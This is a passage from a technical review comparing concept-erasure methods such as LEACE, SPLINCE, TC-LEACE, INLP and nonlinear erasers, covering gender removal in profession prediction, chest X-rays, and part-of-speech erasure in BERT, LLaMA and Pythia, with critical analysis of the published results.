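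Editing several layers of Llama 2 7B made the overshoot worse. Holstege and colleagues fitted each projection to vectors that the earlier projections had already changed. The factual factor, originally 15.71, became 37.94 when they applied SPLINCE to the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. With LEACE, it was 14.30, 14.35 and 26.12. They interpret the high values as greater reliance on factual information. But with SPLINCE the factor changed erratically with the number of layers and reached about five times its original value, so the method seems to have distorted the model's use of factual information rather than preserved it.

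On *Winobias*, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B after SPLINCE fell as the number of edited layers grew. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the number of task classes may be the cause. With 40 professions to predict, SPLINCE has to preserve many directions, which leaves less freedom to keep the edit small.

### Erasing the concept within each task class

Another way to retain more task information is to give up linear guardedness. Holstege and colleagues mention two methods that do this by removing a different subspace: OSCaR (orthogonal subspace correction and rectification) and joint subspace estimation.

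He and colleagues proposed a relaxation that aims to prevent only one of two ways of inferring a sensitive attribute from a representation. The first is through the task label. For example, if most professors in a dataset are men, knowing that someone is a professor reveals something about gender. The second is through differences among people with the same task label. The researchers aim to prevent only the second, because anyone permitted to predict the task can make the first kind of inference.

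Their target, within-class guardedness, requires the concept groups to have equal means among examples with the same task label instead of over the whole dataset. He and colleagues proved that when the task and the concept are correlated, an edit can achieve both within-class and ordinary guardedness only by removing all linear information about the task. In the equation for the shift, within-class guardedness makes m₁ equal to m₀ and the separation d the same in both groups. Ordinary guardedness then requires (π₁ − π₀)d = 0, so d must be zero if the groups have different shares of positives.

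SPLINCE removes linear information about the concept over the whole dataset while preserving the representation's covariance with the task. When the task and the concept are correlated, it therefore has to leave linear information about the concept within at least one task class.

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the method that He and colleagues introduced, applies LEACE to a modified concept with two components, one for each task class y. The component for class y is

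Z − P(Z = 1 | Y = y)

for members of that class and 0 for everyone else. Removing the covariance with both components equalises the concept groups' means within each class, and it deletes at most two dimensions. Fitting the eraser requires both labels, but applying it to new vectors requires neither. The INLP variant in the tweet experiment had the same goal but pursued it with trained classifiers.

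He and colleagues tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
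|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of linear probe and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. Both left similar amounts of information about the tube within each diagnosis, so by this measure LEACE hid the tube no better despite the larger drop. LEACE did make the tube harder to detect for an attacker who had the vectors but not the diagnosis.

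The pattern of the loss matches the predicted shift. With shares of 88% and 11%, a patient with a pneumothorax and a tube should score only 0.23d higher than a patient with neither. Treated cases were easier for the linear probe to detect than untreated ones before erasure, but much harder after LEACE. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status. The neural network lost only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

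He and colleagues also compared SPLINCE with LEACE on these X-rays. The results for refitted linear probes differed by at most 0.009, as expected, because the two projections have the same kernel.

The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the task and the concept. The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities with four image encoders. In their planned test, which averaged over all pairs, TC-LEACE reduced the loss from comparisons between concept groups from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest correlations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one.

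In the same experiment, He and colleagues predicted the loss from LEACE before running it. They measured how well a linear probe separated the task classes within each concept group, then calculated the effect of the shift, assuming normally distributed scores. The predictions explained between 92% and 96% of the variation in this loss across attribute pairs.

TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 in each training set to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. After either edit, nonlinear classifiers still detected the tube well within each diagnosis.

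### Comparing methods at similar leakage

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared methods only at settings where an adjusted measure of linear leakage was below 10%, because leftover concept information can help with the task. They reported worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In *Waterbirds*, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept is whether the background is water or land. The other three contain biographies, tweets and online comments.

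| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Biographies | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.54 | 78.77 | 39.20 | 53.29 |
| INLP | 27.88 | 59.47 | 52.05 | 55.64 |
| LEACE | 13.71 | 59.47 | 50.45 | 52.59 |
| SPLINCE | 13.71 | 58.98 | 50.45 | 52.59 |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.45 | 81.61 | 58.04 | 60.58 |

LEACE and SPLINCE had identical results on three datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth. Erasure raised worst-group accuracy on the tweets, where the original classifier had probably relied on a shortcut, and lowered it sharply on *Waterbirds* and the biographies. Most waterbirds in that dataset appear in front of water, so guardedness should lower the scores of those birds. This may explain why LEACE left one group with an accuracy of 13.71%, far worse than guessing.

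INLP did better than LEACE on *Waterbirds*, but part of its lead may come from concept information it did not remove. INLP's measured leakage was 6.88%, within the 10% limit, while LEACE is designed for zero leakage.

The last row of the table adds a step before erasure. Pont and Garth define the interference between concept and task as

1 − (task score after erasure)/(task score before erasure),

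where the score is the improvement of a fitted linear probe over a constant prediction, and LEACE performs the erasure. With squared loss, this interference equals r², the share of the task's explained variance that erasure removes. They train a transformation of the vectors to reduce the interference, then apply an ordinary eraser. Across seven erasers and four datasets, this step raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 percentage points.

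The comparison is uneven, however. An invertible linear transformation cannot change r, so the added step must discard directions or transform the vectors nonlinearly. It is also trained on the task labels, which INLP and LEACE do not use in their standard forms. The improvement is therefore evidence for relearning the features before erasing a concept, not for any particular projection. When Pont and Garth allowed more leakage on *Waterbirds*, several existing methods recovered much of their accuracy and the gap narrowed.

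## Profession prediction after gender is removed

Predicting which of 28 professions a biography describes is a standard test of how erasing gender affects task performance. In published experiments on the full *Bias in Bios* dataset, the effect of linear erasure on accuracy has ranged from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 6. Methods designed to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers as well have lowered accuracy by 1 to 29 points.

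### Results for linear erasers

The first five rows of the table come from the papers that introduced INLP and LEACE. The last two come from *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023), which reports averages over five runs for INLP and RLACE in the same set-up. "BERT" means BERT's last-layer vector for the whole text, without fine-tuning. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Encoder | Dimensions removed | Head | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy afterwards | TPR gap |
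|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Bag of words | 100 | Refitted | 78.2 → 80.1 | – | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| INLP | FastText | 150 | Refitted | 78.1 → 73.0 | – | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| INLP | BERT | 300 | Refitted | 80.9 → 75.2 | – | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | BERT | 1 | Unclear, probably frozen | 79.3 → 77.3 | Chance (linear probe) | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE | BERT | 1 | Refitted | 79.3 → 78.1 | Chance (linear probe) | 0.198 → 0.158 |
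| INLP, rerun | BERT | – | – | 79.9 → 75.7 | 95.8% (nonlinear probe) | 0.156 → 0.135 |
| RLACE, rerun | BERT | – | – | 79.9 → 79.8 | 98.6% (nonlinear probe) | 0.156 → 0.135 |

The closest equivalent for SAL is the experiment by Holstege and colleagues described earlier, in which SAL lowered task performance by about 3 points with a frozen head and did not lower it after refitting.

In the two reruns, which are the most direct comparison in the table, INLP and RLACE reduced the TPR gap by the same amount, but INLP lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and RLACE by 0.1. Iskander and colleagues found a similar pattern on RoBERTa. INLP reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.107 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while RLACE reduced the gap to 0.118 and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. This is what the theory predicts if INLP deletes many directions that don't need to be removed to guard gender.

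Linear erasure reduced accuracy even less when the encoder had been fine-tuned. Fine-tuned BERT's accuracy of 85.15% fell by 0.07 points with INLP and 0.03 with RLACE. But neither method improved fairness much, since the gap fell only from 0.135 to 0.127 with INLP and 0.129 with RLACE. A nonlinear probe could still identify gender at least 97% of the time.

Accuracy rose after INLP for the bag-of-words vectors, which count how often each word occurs. This looks odd because deleting directions cannot add information about professions. The gain must come from how well the heads fit the data, for example from less overfitting.

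Bag-of-words vectors also let Ravfogel and colleagues see which words the projection affected, by comparing each profession's word weights before and after it. On average across professions, the words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some that seemed unrelated to gender. The weights of words with a known gender bias changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the average word in the vocabulary, so the projection also changed the weights of many other words.

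INLP also weakened the correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it. The correlation fell from 0.883 to 0.470 with BERT vectors, and from 0.896 to 0.425 with FastText, where a biography is the sum of its word vectors. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who also used summed word vectors, had reached a correlation of 0.71 by deleting names and gendered words, which the INLP experiments left in the text.

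### Why refitting restores accuracy and bias together

*LEACE* reports two results for the same erased vectors, and it is unclear how the procedures behind them differ. The first, from fitting a logistic regression to the projected vectors, is an accuracy of 77.3% and a gap of 0.084. The second, from "re-fitting" the logistic regression to the projected vectors, is an accuracy of 78.1% and a gap of 0.158. Taken literally, these are the same procedure, so the results should not differ so much.

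The researchers most likely trained the first head on the original vectors, then froze it and applied it to the erased ones. The paper compares this classifier's accuracy on the projected vectors with its accuracy on the originals, which fits that reading. If it is right, refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2.0 points of lost accuracy but also undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

Guardedness makes the average scores of men and women equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each profession. A refitted head can therefore still give one gender higher scores within a profession and widen the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women.

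Suppose a dataset contains 100 women, of whom 20 are nurses, and 100 men, of whom 5 are nurses. After erasure, one feature equals 4 for the female nurses, −1 for the other women and 0 for all the men. Its mean is zero for both genders, so it linearly guards gender. It also identifies 20 of the 25 nurses, because only the female nurses have the value 4.

An old head may have given this feature no weight because it relied on a stronger gender signal that the eraser has now deleted. If the old head has no other signal to use, it labels nobody a nurse. It then classifies 175 of the 200 people correctly, and its TPR gap is zero because it misses every nurse of either gender. A refitted head will use the feature and identify all 20 female nurses but none of the male ones. It classifies 195 people correctly, but its TPR gap is 1.

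The same may be happening in the biographies. After LEACE removes one direction, weaker traces of gender remain that cancel out over the whole dataset. The new head learns to use these traces wherever they help predict a profession. They help most with members of the profession's majority gender, so accuracy and bias return together. Belrose and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A head fitted by least squares would behave differently, because refitting it after LEACE leaves its scores unchanged, as shown earlier. Logistic regression depends more on the examples near its decision boundary, where men and women can still differ even if their overall averages are equal.

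The comparison with INLP offers some support for this explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier within a single profession, which targets the kind of feature in the nurse example. After refitting, the gap on BERT was 0.095, compared with 0.158 for LEACE. But INLP also removed 300 directions and reduced accuracy several times as much as LEACE did, so the smaller gap may have other causes.

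The choice of classifier head may therefore matter as much as the choice of eraser. Keeping the old head gave the smaller gap here, but guardedness does not guarantee that it always will.

### Why the rows are not like for like

LEACE and INLP had different aims in these experiments, so the table is not a ranking of the two. LEACE makes the average vector for all men equal to the average for all women. The INLP variant in the original experiments had a stricter aim, which was to make the two averages equal within each of the 28 professions. The number of directions INLP removed still reflects its procedure more than this aim, because a method that computed the within-profession differences directly, as TC-LEACE does for two task classes, would need to remove at most 28.

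The gap before erasure also differs, even though all the BERT experiments use the same dataset and nominally the same kind of vector. It is 0.184 in the INLP paper, 0.198 in *LEACE* and 0.156 in the reruns. This spread of 0.042 is slightly larger than the reduction that LEACE achieved with a refitted head. It may come from differences in how the researchers trained the profession classifiers, or from their test sets. Iskander and colleagues tested on about 43,000 biographies, fewer than half as many as Ravfogel and colleagues.

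On BERT, INLP nearly halved the gap in the original experiment but reduced it by only 13% in the rerun, although accuracy fell by a similar amount in both. Changes measured within one paper are therefore more reliable than differences between papers.

The probes also differ. Linear probes could not recover gender after LEACE, while the 95.8% and 98.6% in the last two rows come from a neural network with two hidden layers. These two figures show that a nonlinear classifier can still recover gender nearly every time after erasure that barely changes profession accuracy, but they are not evidence that RLACE hides gender from linear classifiers less well than LEACE does.

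### Methods that remove nonlinear traces

Iskander and colleagues extended INLP to nonlinear probes with iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). In each round, they trained a small neural network to predict gender. Let f(x) be its score, which is zero when the network considers both genders equally likely. IGBP then moves every vector towards the nearest point where the score is zero:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

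If f is linear, this is the projection that INLP uses. A network with rectified linear units is linear within each of many small regions, so the formula projects each vector onto the boundary that its region implies. Vectors in different regions move in different directions, and the method doesn't have to delete a whole dimension. The method's disadvantage is that every new input must pass through the whole series of networks.

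On BERT, IGBP reduced the gap from 0.156 to 0.099 and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. However, a new probe still identified gender 69.7% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing "male".

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which goes back to a single orthogonal projection. It looks for a subspace in which the vectors of men and women have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It measures the difference between the distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many nonlinear functions of the vectors. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE hid gender better for the same number of dimensions, because the main method had trouble removing strong linear signals.

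*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead trains an encoder, a neural network that maps each vector to a new one. The method, Obliviator, reduces the new vectors' dependence on gender while trying to keep their dependence on the original vectors. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relationships. A supervised variant also rewards dependence on the task labels. The encoder may lose useful features if it is trained too little, and too much initial training without the erasure term can make gender harder to remove.

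Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (October 2026) proposed a simpler objective in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They trained an encoder to produce an erased vector of 512 numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the original from it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the erased vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty based on HSIC discourages the encoder from including it. Neither network is trained on the profession labels.

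The reason for using reconstruction comes from information theory. Let X be the original vector, X′ the erased one and Z the concept. If X′ is computed from X and is independent of Z, then

I(X′; X) = H(X | Z) − H(X | X′, Z).

The first term on the right is the limit on perfect erasure given earlier, and it does not depend on the eraser. The second term is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the erased vector X′ and the concept Z are known. An eraser therefore keeps the most information when it makes the original as easy as possible to reconstruct from X′ and Z.

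Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is a poorer measure of what an eraser preserves. With a standard kernel of fixed width, multiplying the erased vectors by a tiny number brings their HSIC with the original vectors close to zero, even though no information is lost. They acknowledge that Obliviator normalises its vectors, which reduces this problem but does not remove it in general.

The table compares nonlinear erasers on BERT. Gender accuracy comes from a newly trained nonlinear probe, and always guessing the more common gender would score about 54%. FaRM and KRaM, two older methods, train neural networks to spread out the vectors of people of the same gender.

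| Method | Gender probe | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | Two hidden layers | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| IGBP | Two hidden layers | 69.7 | 78.8 |
| No erasure | Standard scikit-learn network | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | Standard scikit-learn network | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | Standard scikit-learn network | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | Standard scikit-learn network | 55.9 | 65.5 |
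| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | Standard scikit-learn network | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | Five hidden layers | About 56 | About 56 |
| Obliviator, supervised | Five hidden layers | About 56 | About 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | Five hidden layers | About 56 | About 74 |

The Obliviator figures come from a comparison by Simai and colleagues, who found the same ordering with larger language models. On vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, at a gender accuracy of about 57%, profession accuracy was 76.27% with their autoencoder and 50% to 70% with Obliviator. Without erasure, profession accuracy was 84.81%.

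### How much of the loss is unavoidable

If no classifier can recover gender at all, any profession classifier must assign men and women to each profession at the same rates. The bound that Zhao and Gordon proved for two classes then extends to the 28 professions. The error rates for men and women must add up to at least half the sum, across professions, of the absolute differences between men's and women's true shares.

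Saillenfest and Lemberger's results allow a rough estimate of the highest accuracy possible after perfect erasure. Before erasure, the shares of men and women that their classifier assigned to each profession differed by a total of 0.57 across all professions. If the true shares differ by about as much, the error rates for men and women after perfect erasure must sum to at least 0.285. Women make up about 46% of the dataset, so even if every error fell on them, the overall error rate would be at least 13%, limiting accuracy to about 87%.

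Classifiers on unerased BERT vectors predict profession with only about 80% accuracy, so this bound alone does not require any loss. The true limit is probably lower, because much of the information about profession in BERT's vectors may also reveal gender. But at a gender accuracy of about 56%, published profession accuracies range from 51% to 74%, so much of the accuracy lost with the older methods seems to have been avoidable.

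The guarantees for the autoencoder also assume that everything other than gender is independent of gender, but profession is not. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such dependence in a simulation with three hidden quantities, gradually linking one of them to the concept. The concept remained hidden throughout. The linked quantity became harder to recover as the link grew stronger, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

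### Comparing accuracies at equal leakage

Profession accuracy means little without the matching gender accuracy. Every eraser has a setting that makes it weaker, and an eraser that does nothing keeps the full 80% profession accuracy. Leftover gender information can also raise profession accuracy. RLACE and IGBP have higher profession accuracy than the autoencoder, but a probe can still identify gender 98.6% of the time after RLACE and 69.7% of the time after IGBP.

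The fair procedure is to run each method at several strengths, plot profession accuracy against gender accuracy, and compare the curves at the same gender accuracy. Near chance, a small difference in gender accuracy can come with a large difference in profession accuracy. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the number of dimensions from 150 to 50, gender accuracy fell by only 1.8 points but profession accuracy fell by 11.4. The autoencoder lost much less profession accuracy for each point of gender accuracy removed. Training it for 500 epochs instead of 200 lowered gender accuracy from 60.36% to 54.67% and profession accuracy from 76.32% to 72.29%.

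After erasure with the autoencoder, profession accuracy was about 81% on vectors from LLaMA-3.2-1B, compared with 74% on BERT. But gender accuracy was about 63% on LLaMA, so part of the difference may reflect weaker erasure.

Equal gender accuracy also means equal leakage only if the probes are equally good. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, trained it three times and kept the highest gender accuracy, so their 56% is a stricter result than 56% from a smaller network trained once. Of the other kinds of classifier they tried on their vectors, a nearest-neighbour method had the highest gender accuracy, at 56.8%. However, they trained every eraser with five random seeds and reported only the seed with the best trade-off, so 74% is a favourable result, not an average.

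Methods can rank differently depending on how leakage is measured. Besides accuracy, Saillenfest and Lemberger calculated the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels using a probe. More bits mean gender is harder to learn from the vectors. FaRM scored best, with 237 kilobits, compared with about 193 for LEOPARD at every setting in their comparison. But LEOPARD with 50 dimensions had a gender accuracy of 54.1%, much closer to chance than FaRM's 58.8%.

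The TPR gap can be small even when some classifiers can still recover gender. KRaM reduced the gap by 58%, from 0.156 to 0.065, but lowered accuracy by 28 points. LEACE with the first of its two heads achieved the same percentage reduction and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The two experiments used different classifiers, and a nonlinear one might recover gender from LEACE's vectors and widen the gap again. But if the final classifier is linear and its gap can be measured directly, most of the accuracy loss from nonlinear erasure may be avoidable.

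## Language modelling after part of speech is removed

Knowing a word's part of speech helps a language model predict it. After "the old", for example, a noun is more likely than a preposition. Erasing part of speech should therefore worsen the model's predictions even if the eraser damages nothing else. A drop in performance may mean that the model relied on part of speech, that the edit damaged other information, or both. The output layer also stays frozen in these experiments, so the model may be unable to use information that is still in the vectors.

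### Amnesic probing on BERT

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a property from the vectors at one layer, let the rest of the network run, and measure how well it predicts words. For their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues fitted INLP to BERT's last-layer vectors and stopped once a new classifier came within one point of the majority rate. They ran each experiment twice, once with the word to be predicted visible, so BERT mostly had to copy the input, and once with it masked, as in BERT's training, so BERT had to infer it from the context.

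The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent. Before erasure it was about 94% with the word visible and 57% with the word hidden. The "Random" control removes the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed (visible) | Random | INLP | Directions removed (hidden) | Random | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
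| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 675 | 24.69 | 6.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 240 | 54.55 | 33.28 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 95 | 56.88 | 48.39 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 35 | 57.46 | 56.89 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 52 | 57.27 | 56.19 |

The clearest result came from erasing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, which lowered word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than the control did when the word was visible and 21 points more when it was hidden. The control itself did little harm. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information hardly affected word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in prediction accuracy, although with so few properties they could have detected only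 a very strong one.

The experiment with hidden words provides no evidence about dependency labels. INLP removed a nominal 820 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, so nothing was left. INLP and the control both had an accuracy of 4.67%, presumably what a model would get by always predicting the same common word.

The random-direction control is more useful when the eraser removes fewer directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues proposed using mean projection or LEACE for amnesic probing. LEACE needs to remove at most 40 directions to erase the 41 dependency labels, and in the phrase experiments, removing about 40 random directions hardly affected accuracy.

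Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as a code and fine-tuned the output layer. For the 12 tags, accuracy rose to 97.26% with the word visible and 66.49% with it hidden, both higher than before erasure. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.78% with the word visible and 20.46% with it hidden, so INLP must have removed other useful information.

The full recovery for the 12 tags is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning can also train the output layer to use information that the frozen layer could not. Separating this effect from that of the tags would require fine-tuning the output layer on the erased vectors without giving it the tags.

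### Which words the model gets wrong

The kinds of mistakes BERT makes are better evidence that the tags matter. Elazar and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy on hidden words separately for each part of speech, again after erasing the 12 tags.

| Part of speech of the hidden word | Before erasure (%) | Random (%) | INLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
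| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

Erasure mainly affected the small, closed classes of grammatical words. For example, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

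Linear guardedness would explain this pattern. If the erased vectors go straight to a linear output layer, each word's average score must be the same at determiner positions, noun positions and those of every other part of speech. The word "the" then can't score higher on average where a determiner belongs than where a noun belongs, although a model needs mostly that difference to predict "the". Predicting a word such as "surgeon" depends more on the topic of the sentence, which varies among noun positions and can survive the edit. INLP achieves guardedness only approximately, so the pattern should hold only as a tendency.

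Erasing the directions that separate grammatical words from nouns and verbs may also remove information about word frequency, because grammatical words are among the most frequent words in English.

In a related test, Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between one tag and all the others, using 60 rounds of INLP for each tag. Accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 56.98% to 51.04% for determiners but only to 55.79% for nouns. The random controls scored between 56.05% and 56.49%, so by this measure the information marking a word as a noun hardly mattered.

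### Which layer uses part of speech

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with LEACE on BERT, using 18 tags and visible words. They edited one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers unchanged. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the tag information, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

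They later corrected an error in this experiment's figure. One of them had typed the unedited BERT's accuracy as 0.892 instead of 0.928, which made removing a random subspace appear to improve the model. The correction makes each drop from the baseline 3.6 points larger but does not change which layer has the largest drop.

The move from layer 6 to layer 11 may be due as much to the control as to the eraser. The random projection in the replication removed 18 dimensions, which is close to what LEACE removes but far fewer than the 360 removed by INLP. The original study by Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of a control matched to INLP at every layer. For visible words, it had already found that removing the 12 tags had the largest effect at layer 11, where INLP lowered performance by 41 points more than the control did. The two studies used different sets of tags, but after allowing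 for the number of dimensions removed, the largest effect is at layer 11 in both.

Later layers can rebuild a property after it is erased, so a large effect at layer 11 does not mean that earlier layers make no use of part of speech. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing part of speech at one layer and training new probes for it on later layers. For visible words, erasure in the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasure in the second half of the network. Erasure at layer 11 may have the largest effect simply because only one layer remains to rebuild the property.

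When the words were masked, by contrast, later layers recovered the part-of-speech tags less well after early erasure than after late erasure. After erasure at layer 2, no probe on a later layer exceeded 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. Erasure harmed word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The finding about layer 11 therefore applies to a model that can see the word it has to predict, and not to BERT's normal task of filling in masked words.

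### Erasing the concept at every layer

One way to stop later layers from using a rebuilt concept is to erase it at each of them. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of text, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the vectors that enter the next layer, and continue in this way to the last one.

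The edits have to be fitted in sequence because each one changes the means and covariances in all later layers. Fitting them all to the unedited model might leave some of the concept in place.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on about 4.2 million more, using part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. They compared LEACE with full-rank SAL and with a random projection of the same rank as LEACE. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context.

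| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

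Random erasure had little effect, while LEACE more than doubled every model's loss. Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Loss was lower after LEACE than after SAL, so they also concluded that LEACE is the more "surgical" edit and that SAL does more collateral damage.

Missing information cannot explain all of the damage. A model that had lost all information about the context could still predict each token from its frequency. This unigram baseline has a loss of 2.66 bits on Pythia's test text. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE, and all seven models did worse than their unigram baseline after SAL.

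The excess must come from frozen layers that process the remaining information badly, for example by making confident but wrong predictions from unfamiliar vectors. LEACE raised the loss of Pythia 12B by 2.58 bits, and at least 0.54 bits of that increase must have this cause. The true amount may be much larger, because a model can process its input badly and still beat the baseline.

### Does a lower loss mean a more precise edit?

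Loss rises after an edit both because the edit removes information and because the frozen layers use the remaining information poorly. LEACE and SAL have the same kernel when fitted to the same vectors, so at a single layer they remove the same information. Any difference in loss between them must come from how the frozen layers process the edited vectors. The same effect appeared in the four-point example, where the frozen head had a much higher loss after mean projection than after LEACE.

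This supports the claim that LEACE is more precise than SAL, but the scrubbing experiment compares them less cleanly. After the first edit, the two networks pass different vectors to the next layer, so the later erasers no longer have the same kernel. The SAL edits also had no constant term, so they shifted the mean of the vectors as well as projecting them. Adding a constant would fix this without changing the projection, but the experiment does not show how much of the gap would remain. The LEACE results may also include a few layers where Belrose and colleagues mixed in SAL to stop the vectors from growing.

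LEACE's own loss is harder to justify as a measure of how much a model relies on part of speech. The frozen layers would have to handle the edited vectors well, and in at least three Pythia models they did not. The edit would also have to prevent the network from recovering the tags. Linear guardedness does not ensure this, because the layers are nonlinear and may still recover them.

Of these two errors, misuse raises the loss and makes the model seem more reliant on the concept than it is, while leftover information lowers the loss and makes the model seem less reliant. A lower loss can therefore mean that the erasure did less damage or that it removed less of the concept.

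Comparisons between models have the same problem. Judged by the loss after LEACE, Pythia 6.9B relies on part of speech more than Pythia 12B does, but judged by the loss after SAL, it relies on it less. Scrubbing also makes many more edits to Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, than to Pythia 160M, which has 12, and the distortions from these edits can accumulate, as they did with the Llama gender prompts.

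### Why a random subspace is a weak control

The random control in the scrubbing experiment removed as many dimensions as LEACE, but probably much less of the variation in the vectors. A random subspace with k of d dimensions contains on average k/d of the total variance. For 17 dimensions, this is 2.2% in a model with 768-dimensional vectors and 0.4% in LLaMA 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. The directions that distinguish parts of speech may carry far more. The control therefore shows that deleting a few arbitrary directions is harmless, but leaves open the effect of an equally large edit unrelated to grammar.

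Elazar and colleagues also gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and used INLP to erase these labels. Word-prediction accuracy fell more slowly than when they erased real properties but faster than when they removed random directions. They considered this test unsuitable as a control because it removes information about word identity, which word prediction needs.

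But erasing part of speech also removes some information about word identity. If erasing directions that separate arbitrary groups of words does more damage than erasing random directions, some of the damage beyond the random control may be unrelated to grammar. A stricter test would compare erasing part of speech with erasing arbitrary groupings of words, using edits of the same size.

### Completeness and selectivity

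A drop in task performance is not enough to tell whether an edit removed the right information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures to test this directly. Completeness is the degree to which an edit transforms the target property as intended, and selectivity is the degree to which it leaves other properties unchanged. Both use validation probes, which are classifiers trained on unedited vectors and applied to edited ones without retraining.

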